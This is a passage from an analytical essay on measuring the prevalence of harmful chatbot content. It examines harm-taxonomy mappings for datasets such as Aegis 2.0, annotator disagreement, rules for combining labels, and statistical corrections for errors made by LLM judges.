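The total of 10,527 is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's data, because it would mean that only about 4% of the conversations were safe. In Nvidia's table, 39% of the labels are "Safe", as are 34% of the 1,199 items in the paper's test set. At those rates, roughly 6,800 to 7,200 of 11,000 conversations would be flagged, even if every "Needs Caution" item counted as a risk.

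One possible cause is that the merger folded several Aegis categories into "Other Risks". A taxonomy designed for social media might have no category for someone asking a chatbot how to commit a crime or obtain drugs. In Nvidia's table, criminal planning, "Needs Caution", controlled substances and "Other" add up to 7,389 of the 16,048 labels that are not "Safe", or 46%. Mapping alone could therefore produce the essay's figure, even if the conversations contained nothing unusual. This does not show that de la Torre grouped the categories this way, and other combinations would also come to about 46%.

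Alternatively, the merger may have treated "Safe" as a risk. This could explain both discrepancies, because nearly every conversation would then count as flagged. In Nvidia's test set, "Safe" and "Needs Caution" together make up 47% of all items, so putting both under "Other Risks" would give a result close to the essay's, though this match may also be a coincidence.

De la Torre may also have pooled different annotators' labels, counting a conversation as flagged if any one of them chose a risk. For this to account for all 10,527 flagged conversations, at least one annotator would need to have chosen a risk in nearly nine in ten of the conversations that the majority considered safe. That seems unlikely because the annotators agreed about 74% of the time. Pooling should also produce many conversations with several risks, since each disagreement could add a label, but only 14% of the essay's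 flagged conversations have more than one.

Anyone with the released data can test the last two explanations. Recounting without the "Safe" labels would show whether the flagged total falls to around 7,000. Comparing the number of conversations that at least one annotator flagged with the number that a majority flagged would show how much pooling adds. The same data would show which combinations of categories reach 46%, but identifying the one de la Torre used requires the crosswalk.

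The essay describes "Other Risks" as a label for "ambiguous or emerging harms", which would fit a combination of two Nvidia labels. Nvidia told annotators to choose "Other" if a text was clearly toxic but fitted no category, and "Needs Caution" if they couldn't tell whether it was toxic. If "Other Risks" combines both, the 46% partly reflects annotators' doubts about whether content was harmful at all, and those doubts are weak evidence that the existing harm categories are inadequate.

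### How one ambiguous label changes the total

"Needs Caution" affects more than the size of "Other Risks". It is the largest group in Nvidia's table after "Safe", so the unsafe share of the whole dataset depends on what an analyst does with it:

| Treatment of "Needs Caution" | Unsafe labels | All labels counted | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as unsafe | 16,048 | 26,133 | 61% |
| Leave out | 12,587 | 22,672 | 56% |
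| Count as safe | 12,587 | 26,133 | 48% |

A headline could therefore correctly report either that most of the dataset is unsafe or that less than half of it is.

The label also has two meanings in Nvidia's documents. The annotators' guide describes it as a way to record doubt, with the example "Off-course you want to hurt me!", which could be an accusation, a joke or a line from a story. The instructions for training the guard models also apply it to text that is toxic, unethical or against social norms in general. An analyst who reads the label as doubt might reasonably exclude items with this label, while one who reads it as mild harm could reasonably count them as unsafe.

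Whether "Needs Caution" counts as safe or unsafe affects filters as well as counts. Ghosh and colleagues trained two versions of Llama Guard on the same data, counting the label as unsafe for the "defensive" version and safe for the "permissive" one. The defensive version had the higher F1 score on Nvidia's own test set (0.85 to 0.76), but the permissive version scored higher on OpenAI's moderation dataset (0.77 to 0.68).

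### Making a merged count checkable

Publishing the crosswalk is the easiest safeguard. For each source category, it should give the definition, the target category, the number of items and the reason for any difficult choice. With this table, a reader could have resolved most of the questions about the 46% figure in a few minutes. Analysts can sometimes start from existing mappings. IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), for example, links several risk taxonomies, including AIR 2024 and the AI Risk Repository, in a shared, machine-readable format. Analysts would still need to check that each link suits the labels in their dataset, because two categories can be related without containing the same items.

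When more than one mapping is defensible, the analyst can report a range. The low end counts only the labels that clearly belong in a target category, and the high end adds every label that might belong. For the toxic-content subdomain above, the range is 35% to 53% of the Aegis labels other than "Safe". If the ranges for two categories overlap, their ranking may depend on the mapping; otherwise it is the same under every mapping the analyst considered.

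Removing duplicates matters when an analyst pools datasets that borrow from one another. Onuoha and colleagues found a Swahili resource of 101,014 labelled items assembled from three collections already in the audit. Counting those items as new would have roughly quadrupled the apparent amount of Swahili data. SALAD-Bench and Aegis 2.0 share three sources, including Do-Not-Answer, so combining them could count some prompts twice, possibly under different categories.

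Teams that train models check whether test prompts also appear in their training data, since a model may do well on a prompt merely because it has seen it before. These checks suggest how large the overlap between datasets can be. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that 196 of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts overlapped with a collection of safety training data, 185 of them exactly, compared with only 2 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench. The paper's results exclude the overlapping BeaverTails prompts.

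Removal of overlapping prompts can also be incomplete. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a guard model trained largely on Russian text, reports that 21.3% of the prompts in the Aegis 2.0 test set still overlapped with the training data after removal. Of the 1,964 test prompts, 176 appeared in the training data word for word. At the stage that supplied most of the data, the developers had deleted only exact matches of whole messages, because a stricter rule removed too many harmless Russian examples that resembled harmful ones.

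*Chain of Risk* looks for near-copies using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words or word fragments that two prompts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Two prompts that share eight of ten distinct words score 0.8. The analyst has to choose the score at which prompts count as copies. Setting it too high will leave lightly edited copies in the data, and setting it too low will delete separate requests that happen to use similar words. Matching prompts may also have different replies, since BeaverTails and Aegis used different models to answer them. The analyst should then count the request once but may keep both replies.

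Prompts that appear in two datasets have a label from each, so the analyst can use them to test the crosswalk before deleting the duplicates. If the crosswalk equates "violence" in one dataset with "violence" in the other, most shared prompts with the first label should also have the second. If many are labeled "weapons" in the second dataset instead, the match is probably wrong, or the two groups of annotators applied their rules differently. The test works best with labels on the prompt alone, since a label on a whole conversation may reflect a reply that appears in only one of the datasets.

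## How far human annotators agree

Annotators who follow the same rules still disagree about many conversations. The Aegis annotators, for example, agreed about 74% of the time. Whether that is good depends partly on how often they would have agreed by chance.

### What 74% agreement means

Suppose two annotators each mark 60% of conversations unsafe, but choose them at random. Both will say "unsafe" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and "safe" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they will agree on 52% of conversations without reading any. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, measures agreement beyond this level:

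κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. If two annotators agree on 74% of conversations and would agree on 52% by chance, kappa is (0.74 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52), or about 0.46.

Raw agreement is even less informative when a harm is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 100 of 10,000 conversations unsafe, but never the same ones. They disagree about 200 conversations and agree about the other 9,800, so raw agreement is 98%. Chance agreement is 98.02%, so kappa is about zero. If both had marked 75 of the same conversations unsafe, raw agreement would rise only to 99.5%, but kappa would rise to about 0.75.

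Ghosh and colleagues don't report enough to compute kappa for Aegis. They gathered at least three annotations per item but don't explain what their 74% agreement figure measures. If 74% is the average agreement between pairs of annotators on whether an item is unsafe, and each annotator marks about 60% of items unsafe, kappa is 0.46. If 74% is the share of items on which all three annotators gave the same verdict, pairs agreed about 83% of the time and kappa is about 0.64. If 74% is the share of pairs that chose the same label from Nvidia's 15, chance agreement is about 20% and kappa is about 0.68.

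The 74% agreement figure in *AEGIS2.0* probably describes the earlier version of the dataset. *AEGIS2.0* repeats both that figure and the total of 86,736 annotations from the first paper, but three annotations for each of the 29,048 items that people labelled in the larger dataset would come to at least 87,144.

A prevalence estimate can be correct even when annotators often disagree. Two annotators who each mark 60% of conversations unsafe report the same prevalence, even if they disagree about a quarter of the conversations. The estimate depends more on the choice of annotator when the same annotator chooses "unsafe" in most of the disagreements.

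### What DICES found

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings to study disagreement in detail. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation. For DICES-350, the smaller of their two datasets, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations, in which other people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The team aimed for equal numbers of raters in each combination of age group and ethnic group.

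Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy breaches. A rating counted as unsafe if any answer was "yes". The team removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the 36,400 ratings from the other 104 people, 33% were unsafe, just over 60% safe and 6% unsure.

In-house trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict on 34% of them. 30% of the conversations were rated unsafe only by the experts and 4% only by the crowd, so the experts' unsafe share was 26 percentage points higher. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary chats, which contain fewer provocations, but it shows how much an estimate can depend on who labels the conversations.

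Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.241 for DICES-350 in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance agreement, but it works with any number of raters. Agreement was about as low for datasets of offensive text (0.287) and toxic text (0.272), and higher for politeness ratings (0.440). The DICES figure may be slightly too low, because Xu and colleagues list all 123 raters, including the 19 whom the original team removed.

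### Mistakes, unclear rules and differences of judgment

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement. Annotators may misunderstand the task or do it badly, the rules may be unclear, or annotators may understand the rules and still disagree about what is harmful. Better training can reduce mistakes and clearer wording can settle some ambiguities, but when annotators disagree about what is harmful, someone has to decide whose views to count.

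To tell these apart, the team used the labels in DICES-350 to infer simple rules about which features of an exchange led annotators to mark it unsafe. They compared each annotator's rules with rules inferred from the experts' labels, which revealed mistakes and unclear guidelines. They also compared the rules of demographic groups with one another, which revealed differences of judgment. Their examples include:

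- Some annotators marked an exchange unsafe because the user was offensive, even though the chatbot had replied safely. The task was to judge the reply, so this was a mistake.
- Others marked a reply unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to what the user said. The guidelines did not make clear whether changing the subject was enough.
- When a user argued that the Earth was flat, the chatbot responded kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it.

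Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that unclear rules and differences of judgment can be hard to separate as causes of disagreement. A rule that says changing the subject is acceptable would make the labels more consistent, but only by requiring all annotators to follow one group's judgment. The examples don't show how much of the disagreement comes from each cause.

### How much raters' backgrounds explain

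Dataset makers often acknowledge that their annotators are too similar. Ji and colleagues, for example, say that the 70 crowdworkers who labelled BeaverTails had relatively limited demographic diversity. Later studies suggest that an annotator's background affects some labels but explains only a small part of the overall disagreement.

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that reported both the demographics and the countries of their raters. In six of the eight, cultural background helped to predict ratings even after the researchers accounted for demographics. But the effect was small, with cultural background and demographics each accounting for about 5% of the variation between raters on average.

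Culture mattered more for particular items. Saakyan and colleagues used a global survey of values to divide countries into four groups, then looked for items that most people in exactly one group would probably consider unsafe. In DICES-990, a larger companion dataset with raters in the United States and India, 130 of the 990 conversations (13%) met this criterion. Of these, 107 were unsafe only to the more traditional group and 23 only to the more secular one. A team with only secular raters would therefore have missed more of these conversations than one with only traditional raters.

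The definition is fairly loose because it requires only more than a 50% chance that the groups disagree in this way. About 10% of items across the datasets met it, but only about 3% did when the team raised the required probability to 70%.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximally harmful). The raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed traits to interact. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. One prompt that divided people asked which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. The team deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so the study does not show how often people would disagree about ordinary conversations.

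Xu and colleagues also describe the demographic signal in DICES-350 as weak. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of toxicity ratings, reports that only two annotator characteristics, neither of them demographic, predicted ratings in all three splits of the data: whether annotators were fine with seeing the comment, and whether they thought it should be removed. Those attitudes are so close to the rating itself that they explain little about it.

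A varied pool of raters helps a team notice content that only some groups consider harmful. But another equally varied pool might give different labels, especially if each item has only a few raters.

### How combining labels changes the count

Dataset makers usually reduce several annotators' verdicts to one label, but they use different rules. Egida, a dataset of chatbot replies, has five annotators per reply, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses their majority verdict. *DT-Guard* (2026), which describes a guard model, relabels an item "Borderline" if its votes split two to one.

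Suppose three annotators look for threats and harassment in 1,000 conversations, none of which contains both. Threats are usually obvious, but harassment is often a matter of opinion.

| Annotators who flag the conversation | Threats | Harassment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Two | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| One | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| None | | | 840 |

The same votes produce very different results under three common rules:

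| Rule for counting a conversation as unsafe | Unsafe conversations | Prevalence | Threats as a share of unsafe conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three annotators flag it | 40 | 4% | 75% |
| A majority flag it | 70 | 7% | 57% |
| Any annotator flags it | 160 | 16% | 31% |

The unsafe share is four times as high under the loosest rule as under the strictest. Threats are more common than harassment under the first two rules, but harassment is more than twice as common as threats under the third. Pairs of annotators still agree 92% of the time on whether a conversation is unsafe, so a reader who saw only that figure might not suspect that the results depend so much on the rule.

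Majority voting filters out most random mistakes. If each annotator independently flags 2% of harmless conversations by accident, a majority of three will flag only about 0.1% of them, while the any-annotator rule will flag about 6%. But a majority vote also removes the 80 conversations that only one annotator considered harassment, whether that annotator was careless or noticed something the others missed.

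Most annotators can consider a conversation unsafe without agreeing on the category of harm, for example when one chooses "hate", another chooses "harassment" and the third chooses "safe". In Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues used three language models to label replies and counted a reply as unsafe if at least two of them labelled it unsafe, but they kept every harm category, even those assigned by only one model.

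Small panels also make individual labels unstable. If 40% of potential raters would call a conversation unsafe, a random panel of three has a 35% chance of giving it an unsafe majority. With 25 raters, the chance falls to 15%. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used DICES-350 to simulate comparisons between two models, one of which had 30% of its answers randomly altered. When they scored the models against majority labels, they needed about 5,000 ratings, with 40 raters per conversation, to detect the difference reliably. The best number of raters per item varies by task. For a dataset of social media comments, one rating per comment was sufficient if there were enough comments.

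### Whether to reduce disagreement or report it

Some researchers treat disagreement between annotators mainly as a sign that the rules are incomplete. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) describe how their team at Cisco replaced short category definitions with long documents that settle difficult cases in advance. The harassment document is more than 300 lines long and covers questions such as whether hostility towards an AI counts.

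Human annotators still struggled to apply these documents consistently. On 392 conversations from the HarmBench test set, three annotators disagreed about harmful intent in 2% of cases for hate speech, 4% for harassment and 30% for non-violent crime. Berlin and Swanda found two recurring mistakes. Annotators often chose a single category, such as financial harm, instead of judging each category separately. They also flagged alarming language that the written rules excluded, such as a death threat with no identifiable target. Three language models given the same documents were more consistent, disagreeing in only 8% of cases for non-violent crime, although consistent labels can still be wrong.

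On this view, a prevalence figure measures how often conversations break a particular written rule, and any remaining disagreement is measurement error. The figure is only meaningful alongside the rule. When Berlin and Swanda had one model apply six definitions of non-violent crime to the HarmBench conversations, two definitions gave different verdicts in 21% to 59% of cases, depending on the pair.

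Others argue that disagreement is information researchers should keep. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups in DICES-350 had distinctive reasons for considering some replies unsafe when the overall majority had labelled them safe. Disagreement can also persist among specialists. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of mental health safety, attributes experts' disagreements to different professional frameworks and norms rather than to demographics.

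On this view, a report should give more than a single percentage. In the example above, it could say that all three annotators considered 4% of conversations unsafe and that they disagreed about another 12%. If groups of raters differ consistently, it could also give a figure for each group. Readers could then see how much of the estimate depends on contested cases.

Keeping every vote preserves careless mistakes, which Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge are hard to separate from sincere disagreement. They removed raters who showed signs of poor work but published all the votes of those who remained. A company measuring how often users break its rules can reasonably enforce one interpretation, but anyone estimating how often people encounter harmful replies needs to report the disagreement, because a written rule can't settle what different people find harmful.

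### Audits of published labels

High agreement does not prove that labels are correct, because annotators can make the same mistake. Finding such mistakes requires reviewing the labels again, which Nvidia's project leads did for about 15% of the Aegis items. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how many labels were wrong.

In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware, a company that makes guard models, reviewed its models' apparent errors on seven public test sets, including Aegis and Aegis 2.0. It concluded that most of the "harmful" prompts its models missed were harmless and had been mislabelled. The smaller model missed an average of 9.5% of the prompts labelled harmful. If more than half of those were mislabelled, then roughly 5% or more of all the "harmful" labels were wrong, and the test sets contain less harmful content than their labels indicate.

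Astroware has an interest in blaming the labels, because doing so makes its models look better. The audit also covered only cases in which the model and the label disagreed, so it could not find any where both were wrong in the same way. For comparison, *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites earlier research in which an average of 3.4% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular datasets, including collections of photographs and product reviews.

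Harm categories may be less reliable than the basic safe or unsafe verdict. For *ATBench* (2026), a safety test set of records of AI agents carrying out tasks, two reviewers checked every record and a third resolved their disagreements. They changed 5 safe or unsafe verdicts and 165 of the more detailed labels, such as the source of the risk or the type of harm. An automated process had produced the original labels, so these numbers don't measure human error, but they suggest that checking only the safe or unsafe verdicts can miss most of the errors that would affect a chart of harm categories.

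## Automated labels and the arithmetic of rare harms

Classifiers and LLM judges do most of the labelling in the largest collections, and they also make mistakes. Their false alarms matter most when a harm is rare.

### How false alarms inflate a low rate

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a labeller flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, or 1 minus the specificity. All three depend on a reference verdict, usually made by careful human reviewers, who disagree about many conversations.

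The share of conversations that a labeller flags, called the observed rate, combines the true cases it catches with the non-cases it wrongly flags:

observed rate = (true prevalence × sensitivity) + ((1 − true prevalence) × false positive rate)

Suppose a chatbot encourages self-harm in 1,000 of a million conversations, a true prevalence of 0.1%. An automated judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000. The judge therefore flags 0.19% of conversations, nearly twice the true rate, and 53% of its flags are false, even though it labels 99.9% of conversations correctly. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for content on Pinterest and also finds that about half the flags would be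 false.

The size of the error depends on how common the harm is. The same judge would produce these results:

| True prevalence | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 53% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 1% |

At a true prevalence of about 1%, the false alarms and missed cases cancel out. The judge's estimate is too high below that prevalence and too low above it. A balanced test set would not reveal the problem, because if half the conversations were harmful, only about 0.1% of the flags would be false. A weaker judge can produce much larger errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which would report a rate of 30% when the true rate is zero.

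False alarms also make changes in the true rate look smaller than they are. If a company halved the true rate from 0.1% to 0.05%, the observed rate would fall by only 24%, from 0.19% to 0.145%.

### False positive rates in practice

A false positive rate of 0.1% is optimistic for many current guard models. *PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its guard model flagged an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of users' messages and 2.3% to 2.8% of replies in real-world text traffic considered benign. With a false positive rate of 4%, a harm with a true prevalence of 0.1% would have an observed rate of about 4.1%, and about 98% of the flags would be false. Guard models cover many kinds of harm, though, so a judge for one narrowly defined harm may have a much lower false positive rate.

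Human reviewers can raise more false alarms than language models. On one of Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, a majority vote of three language models had a false positive rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single trained reviewer, so the reviewer's rate was at least 2.7%. Such test sets probably contain a larger share of difficult cases than ordinary traffic.

One way to reduce false positives is to count a conversation only if two labellers flag it. Akpinar and colleagues do this by passing a simple classifier's flags to an LLM judge, and Anthropic's researchers have also used a screening classifier. If the classifier flags 5% of harmless conversations and the judge wrongly confirms 2% of those, the combined false positive rate is 0.1%. However, each stage can miss true cases. If each catches 90% of those that reach it, the combined sensitivity is 81%. The judge may also do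 worse than its usual error rate suggests, because it is more likely to mislabel harmless conversations that the classifier has already mislabelled.

### Sampling rare cases without distorting the rate

A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about ten cases of a harm that occurs in 0.1% of conversations. Dobi and colleagues find more cases for the same effort by sampling more heavily where violations are likely, then correcting the estimate for the uneven sampling.

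One system estimates what share of views on Pinterest goes to content that breaks a given rule. Each day, it draws items with a probability that depends on the number of views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. It labels these items using a language model that can read both text and images. It then divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection.

The risk score affects only which items enter the sample, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a year of daily use, the method raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times, compared with sampling by views alone. Relying too heavily on the score can also make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made the margin of error 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few items with a tiny chance of selection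 received very large weights and dominated the result.

The same design could work for chatbot conversations, but it doesn't remove labelling errors. If the language model wrongly flags a harmless item that had a low risk score, that item gets a large weight. On average, false alarms therefore inflate the estimate as much as they would in a simple random sample.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the observed rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides of the formula for the observed rate gives:

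observed rate − false positive rate = true prevalence × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Dividing by the term in brackets then isolates the true prevalence:

true prevalence = (observed rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the self-harm example, this is (0.19% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), which recovers the true 0.1%.

The correction works poorly if the analyst doesn't know the false positive rate precisely. Suppose the sensitivity is 90% but the specificity could be anything from 99.8% to 100%. If it is 100%, every flag is correct, and the true prevalence is the observed flag rate of 0.19% divided by 0.9, or 0.21%. If it is 99.8%, the judge would flag 0.2% of conversations even if none were harmful, which is more than the observed rate. The formula then gives a slightly negative number, which the analyst has to treat as zero. The true prevalence could therefore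 be anything from zero to 0.21%.

Uncertainty about sensitivity matters much less than uncertainty about the false positive rate. If the false positive rate is exactly 0.1% and the sensitivity is between 80% and 100%, the corrected rate lies between 0.09% and 0.11%. Dobi and colleagues therefore concentrate their checks on non-cases. They also prefer to monitor the judge's error rates over time instead of always applying the correction.

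The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge is barely better than chance. It divides by sensitivity minus the false positive rate, a quantity known as Youden's J. J is zero for a judge that flags conversations at random, so the corrected estimate is undefined. When J is small, slight errors in the other numbers become large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that the corrected estimate can be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

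Analysts who use the correction should include this uncertainty in the published range. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that tests language models for authoritarian leanings, does so by repeatedly resampling both the human-labelled data used to measure the judge's errors and the data used to make the estimate.

### The rule of three

Showing that a false positive rate is very low takes many checks. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false positives in *n* independent non-cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An analyst who sees no false positives in *n* non-cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. This is known as the rule of three. Kaur's bound of 0.57% for 520 clean test prompts follows from the same reasoning.

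To show that a judge's false positive rate is below 0.1%, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 non-cases without finding an error. If they found one error, they would need to check about 4,700 in total.

Even if a test on a smaller sample finds no false positives, the true false positive rate could still be high enough to matter for rare harms. *BACGUARD* (2026) describes a filter that blocks unauthorised requests to web applications. In one test, the filter let through all 1,732 legitimate requests. The paper gives an upper bound of 0.22% on the false positive rate, slightly more cautious than the 0.17% from the rule of three. If the self-harm judge had a false positive rate of 0.22%, false positives alone could account for its entire observed rate of 0.19%.

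The rule works for any rare event, including missed cases. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, applies it to a random sample of 600 conversations, for which the bound is 0.5%.

Sensitivity is harder to measure in a random sample, because 3,000 conversations would contain only about three true cases at a prevalence of 0.1%. Analysts therefore usually measure it on curated data and assume it is the same in real traffic.

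### Checking both flagged and unflagged conversations

Instead of measuring sensitivity and specificity, reviewers can check one random sample of the flagged conversations and another of the unflagged ones. The true prevalence is then:

(flagged share × share of flags that are correct) + (unflagged share × share of unflagged conversations that are cases)

Many studies check only the cases that the labeller flagged. This measures precision, the share of flags that are correct, but does not show how many cases the labeller missed. Akpinar and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they can't estimate prevalence in outside datasets. They ran four detectors on the same 10,066 chatbot replies from WildChat, looking for behaviours such as claiming emotions. The detectors flagged between 0.4% and 3.8% of replies, a ninefold difference. It is also puzzling that the combined system flagged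 1.5% of replies while the LLM judge alone flagged 0.4%, because the combined system counts only replies that the judge confirms.

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, two detectors flagged 3.0% of users' messages as possible hostility towards a chatbot. After checking samples of the flags, mostly with an LLM judge, the researchers lowered the estimate to 0.90%. They also checked 29 messages that neither a word-based detector nor a broader content filter had flagged, and found 4 cases of mistreatment in a broader sense. If those 29 were typical of unflagged messages, missed cases would make up about 13% of all messages, far more than the 5% that the two tools flagged. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but it shows that correcting only for false alarms can leave a large undercount.

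Even a much larger check can leave the answer uncertain. In the self-harm example, correct flags make up 0.09% of all conversations. If reviewers read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found no missed cases, then by the rule of three, up to 0.1% of all unflagged conversations could still be missed cases. The true prevalence could then be as high as 0.19%.

Studies also use the same name for different error rates. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), which looks for posts in which AI agents reveal information about their owners, reports a "false negative rate" of 1.7%. This is the share of unflagged posts that turned out to be cases (6 of 361), but the term normally means the share of true cases that the labeller missed. The two rates can be very different, as with the self-harm judge, which misses 10% of true cases although only 0.01% of its unflagged conversations are cases. Using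 one rate in place of the other in the Rogan-Gladen formula would give the wrong answer.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a large number of machine labels with a small random sample of human ones. In its simplest form, it measures how far the judge's rate is from the human rate in the sample and subtracts the difference from the judge's rate for the full collection:

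PPI estimate = judge's rate in the full collection − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose the judge flags 0.19% of a million conversations, and people label another 10,000 chosen at random from the same source. In that sample, the judge flags 19 conversations and people find 10 true cases, so the judge's rate is 0.09 percentage points too high. The corrected estimate for the million is 0.19% − 0.09%, or 0.10%. The analyst doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

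The human labels alone would have given the same answer here, because 10 cases in 10,000 is also 0.10%. The judge becomes useful when the sample is unrepresentative by chance. A refined method called PPI++ starts with the human rate and adjusts it:

PPI++ estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full collection − judge's rate in the sample)

The number λ is the weight given to the judge's labels. Suppose the sample contains 25 flagged conversations and 13 true cases. The human labels alone would give an estimated prevalence of 0.13%. But the judge flagged 0.25% of the sample and only 0.19% of the full collection, so true cases are probably more common in the sample than in the collection. With λ at 0.47, the estimate falls to 0.10%. Simple PPI always sets λ to 1 and would overcorrect to 0.07%, because it treats every extra flag as an extra case when only about half of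 the judge's flags are correct.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give formulas for the precision of each method. Applying them to the self-harm example, with a million machine labels and 10,000 human ones, gives the following standard errors, which measure how far an estimate typically falls from the truth because of chance in sampling:

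| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.032 |
| Simple PPI | 0.033 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.037 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.024 |

For a harm this rare, Rogan-Gladen and simple PPI are slightly less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. PPI++ is more precise, and matching it with human labels alone would take about 17,000 of them instead of 10,000. But its standard error is still about a quarter of the true rate. The formulas are only approximate when the sample contains around ten true cases, and an analyst would have to estimate the best λ from the same few cases.

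Chen and colleagues tested the methods on more common outcomes, with true rates from 10% to 90%, and Rogan-Gladen again did worst. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen's margins of error were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. The researchers also estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using human verdicts on a tenth of the comparisons. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while the Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide, too wide to be useful.

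*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for when human labels are scarce. It estimates the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This makes the estimate more stable but slightly biased. Its average squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower than the best alternative when the method also let the judge's error rates vary with its confidence. If the chosen range is wrong, the bias can outweigh the gain in stability.

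### When error rates do not transfer

PPI needs human labels from the same population as the conversations it describes. Rogan-Gladen can reuse error rates from another population, which saves labelling but assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in both. Several recent results suggest that this assumption is often false.

False positive rates depend on what the harmless conversations are about. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a classifier on seven sets of harmless prompts. The version built on a Llama model had a specificity of 100% on mathematics and programming but 94.7% on Alpaca, a set of general instructions. An analyst who applied the 98.8% average to a chatbot that people use mainly for programming would subtract far too many false alarms.

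Tuning a classifier on harmful examples can make it useless on ordinary ones. In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) tested their Polish safety classifier on a set of texts, 97% of which involved crime. A program that labelled every text as crime and nothing else would score 0.910 out of 1 on one common measure of accuracy. When they used this test set to choose the threshold for flagging crime, their classifier flagged every safe text as well.

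A change in style can also make a judge less accurate. Akpinar and colleagues ran their judge on conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, and it flagged 26.7% of the replies as claims to have a physical body. Many of these replies were role-play with stage directions between asterisks, which the judge may have labelled as literal claims. On the same conversations, only 38% of their simple classifier's flags were correct, compared with 76% on their original test set. A difference in how common the behaviours are may explain part of that fall, because precision drops when cases are rarer even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

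*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested LLM judges in five languages and found that they mostly applied their default safety standards even when the prompt gave them a different policy. A judge that performs well under one harm taxonomy may therefore keep applying similar standards when an analyst asks it to use another.

An LLM judge's error rates can even depend on which model wrote the replies. Fiedler asked LLM judges to grade two models' answers to the same biology questions. One judge had a Youden's J of 0.38 on the first model's answers and 0.09, close to guessing, on the second's. Using one set of error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better. A company could make the same kind of mistake if it measured its judge's errors on last year's chatbot and used those error rates to compare that chatbot with this year's.

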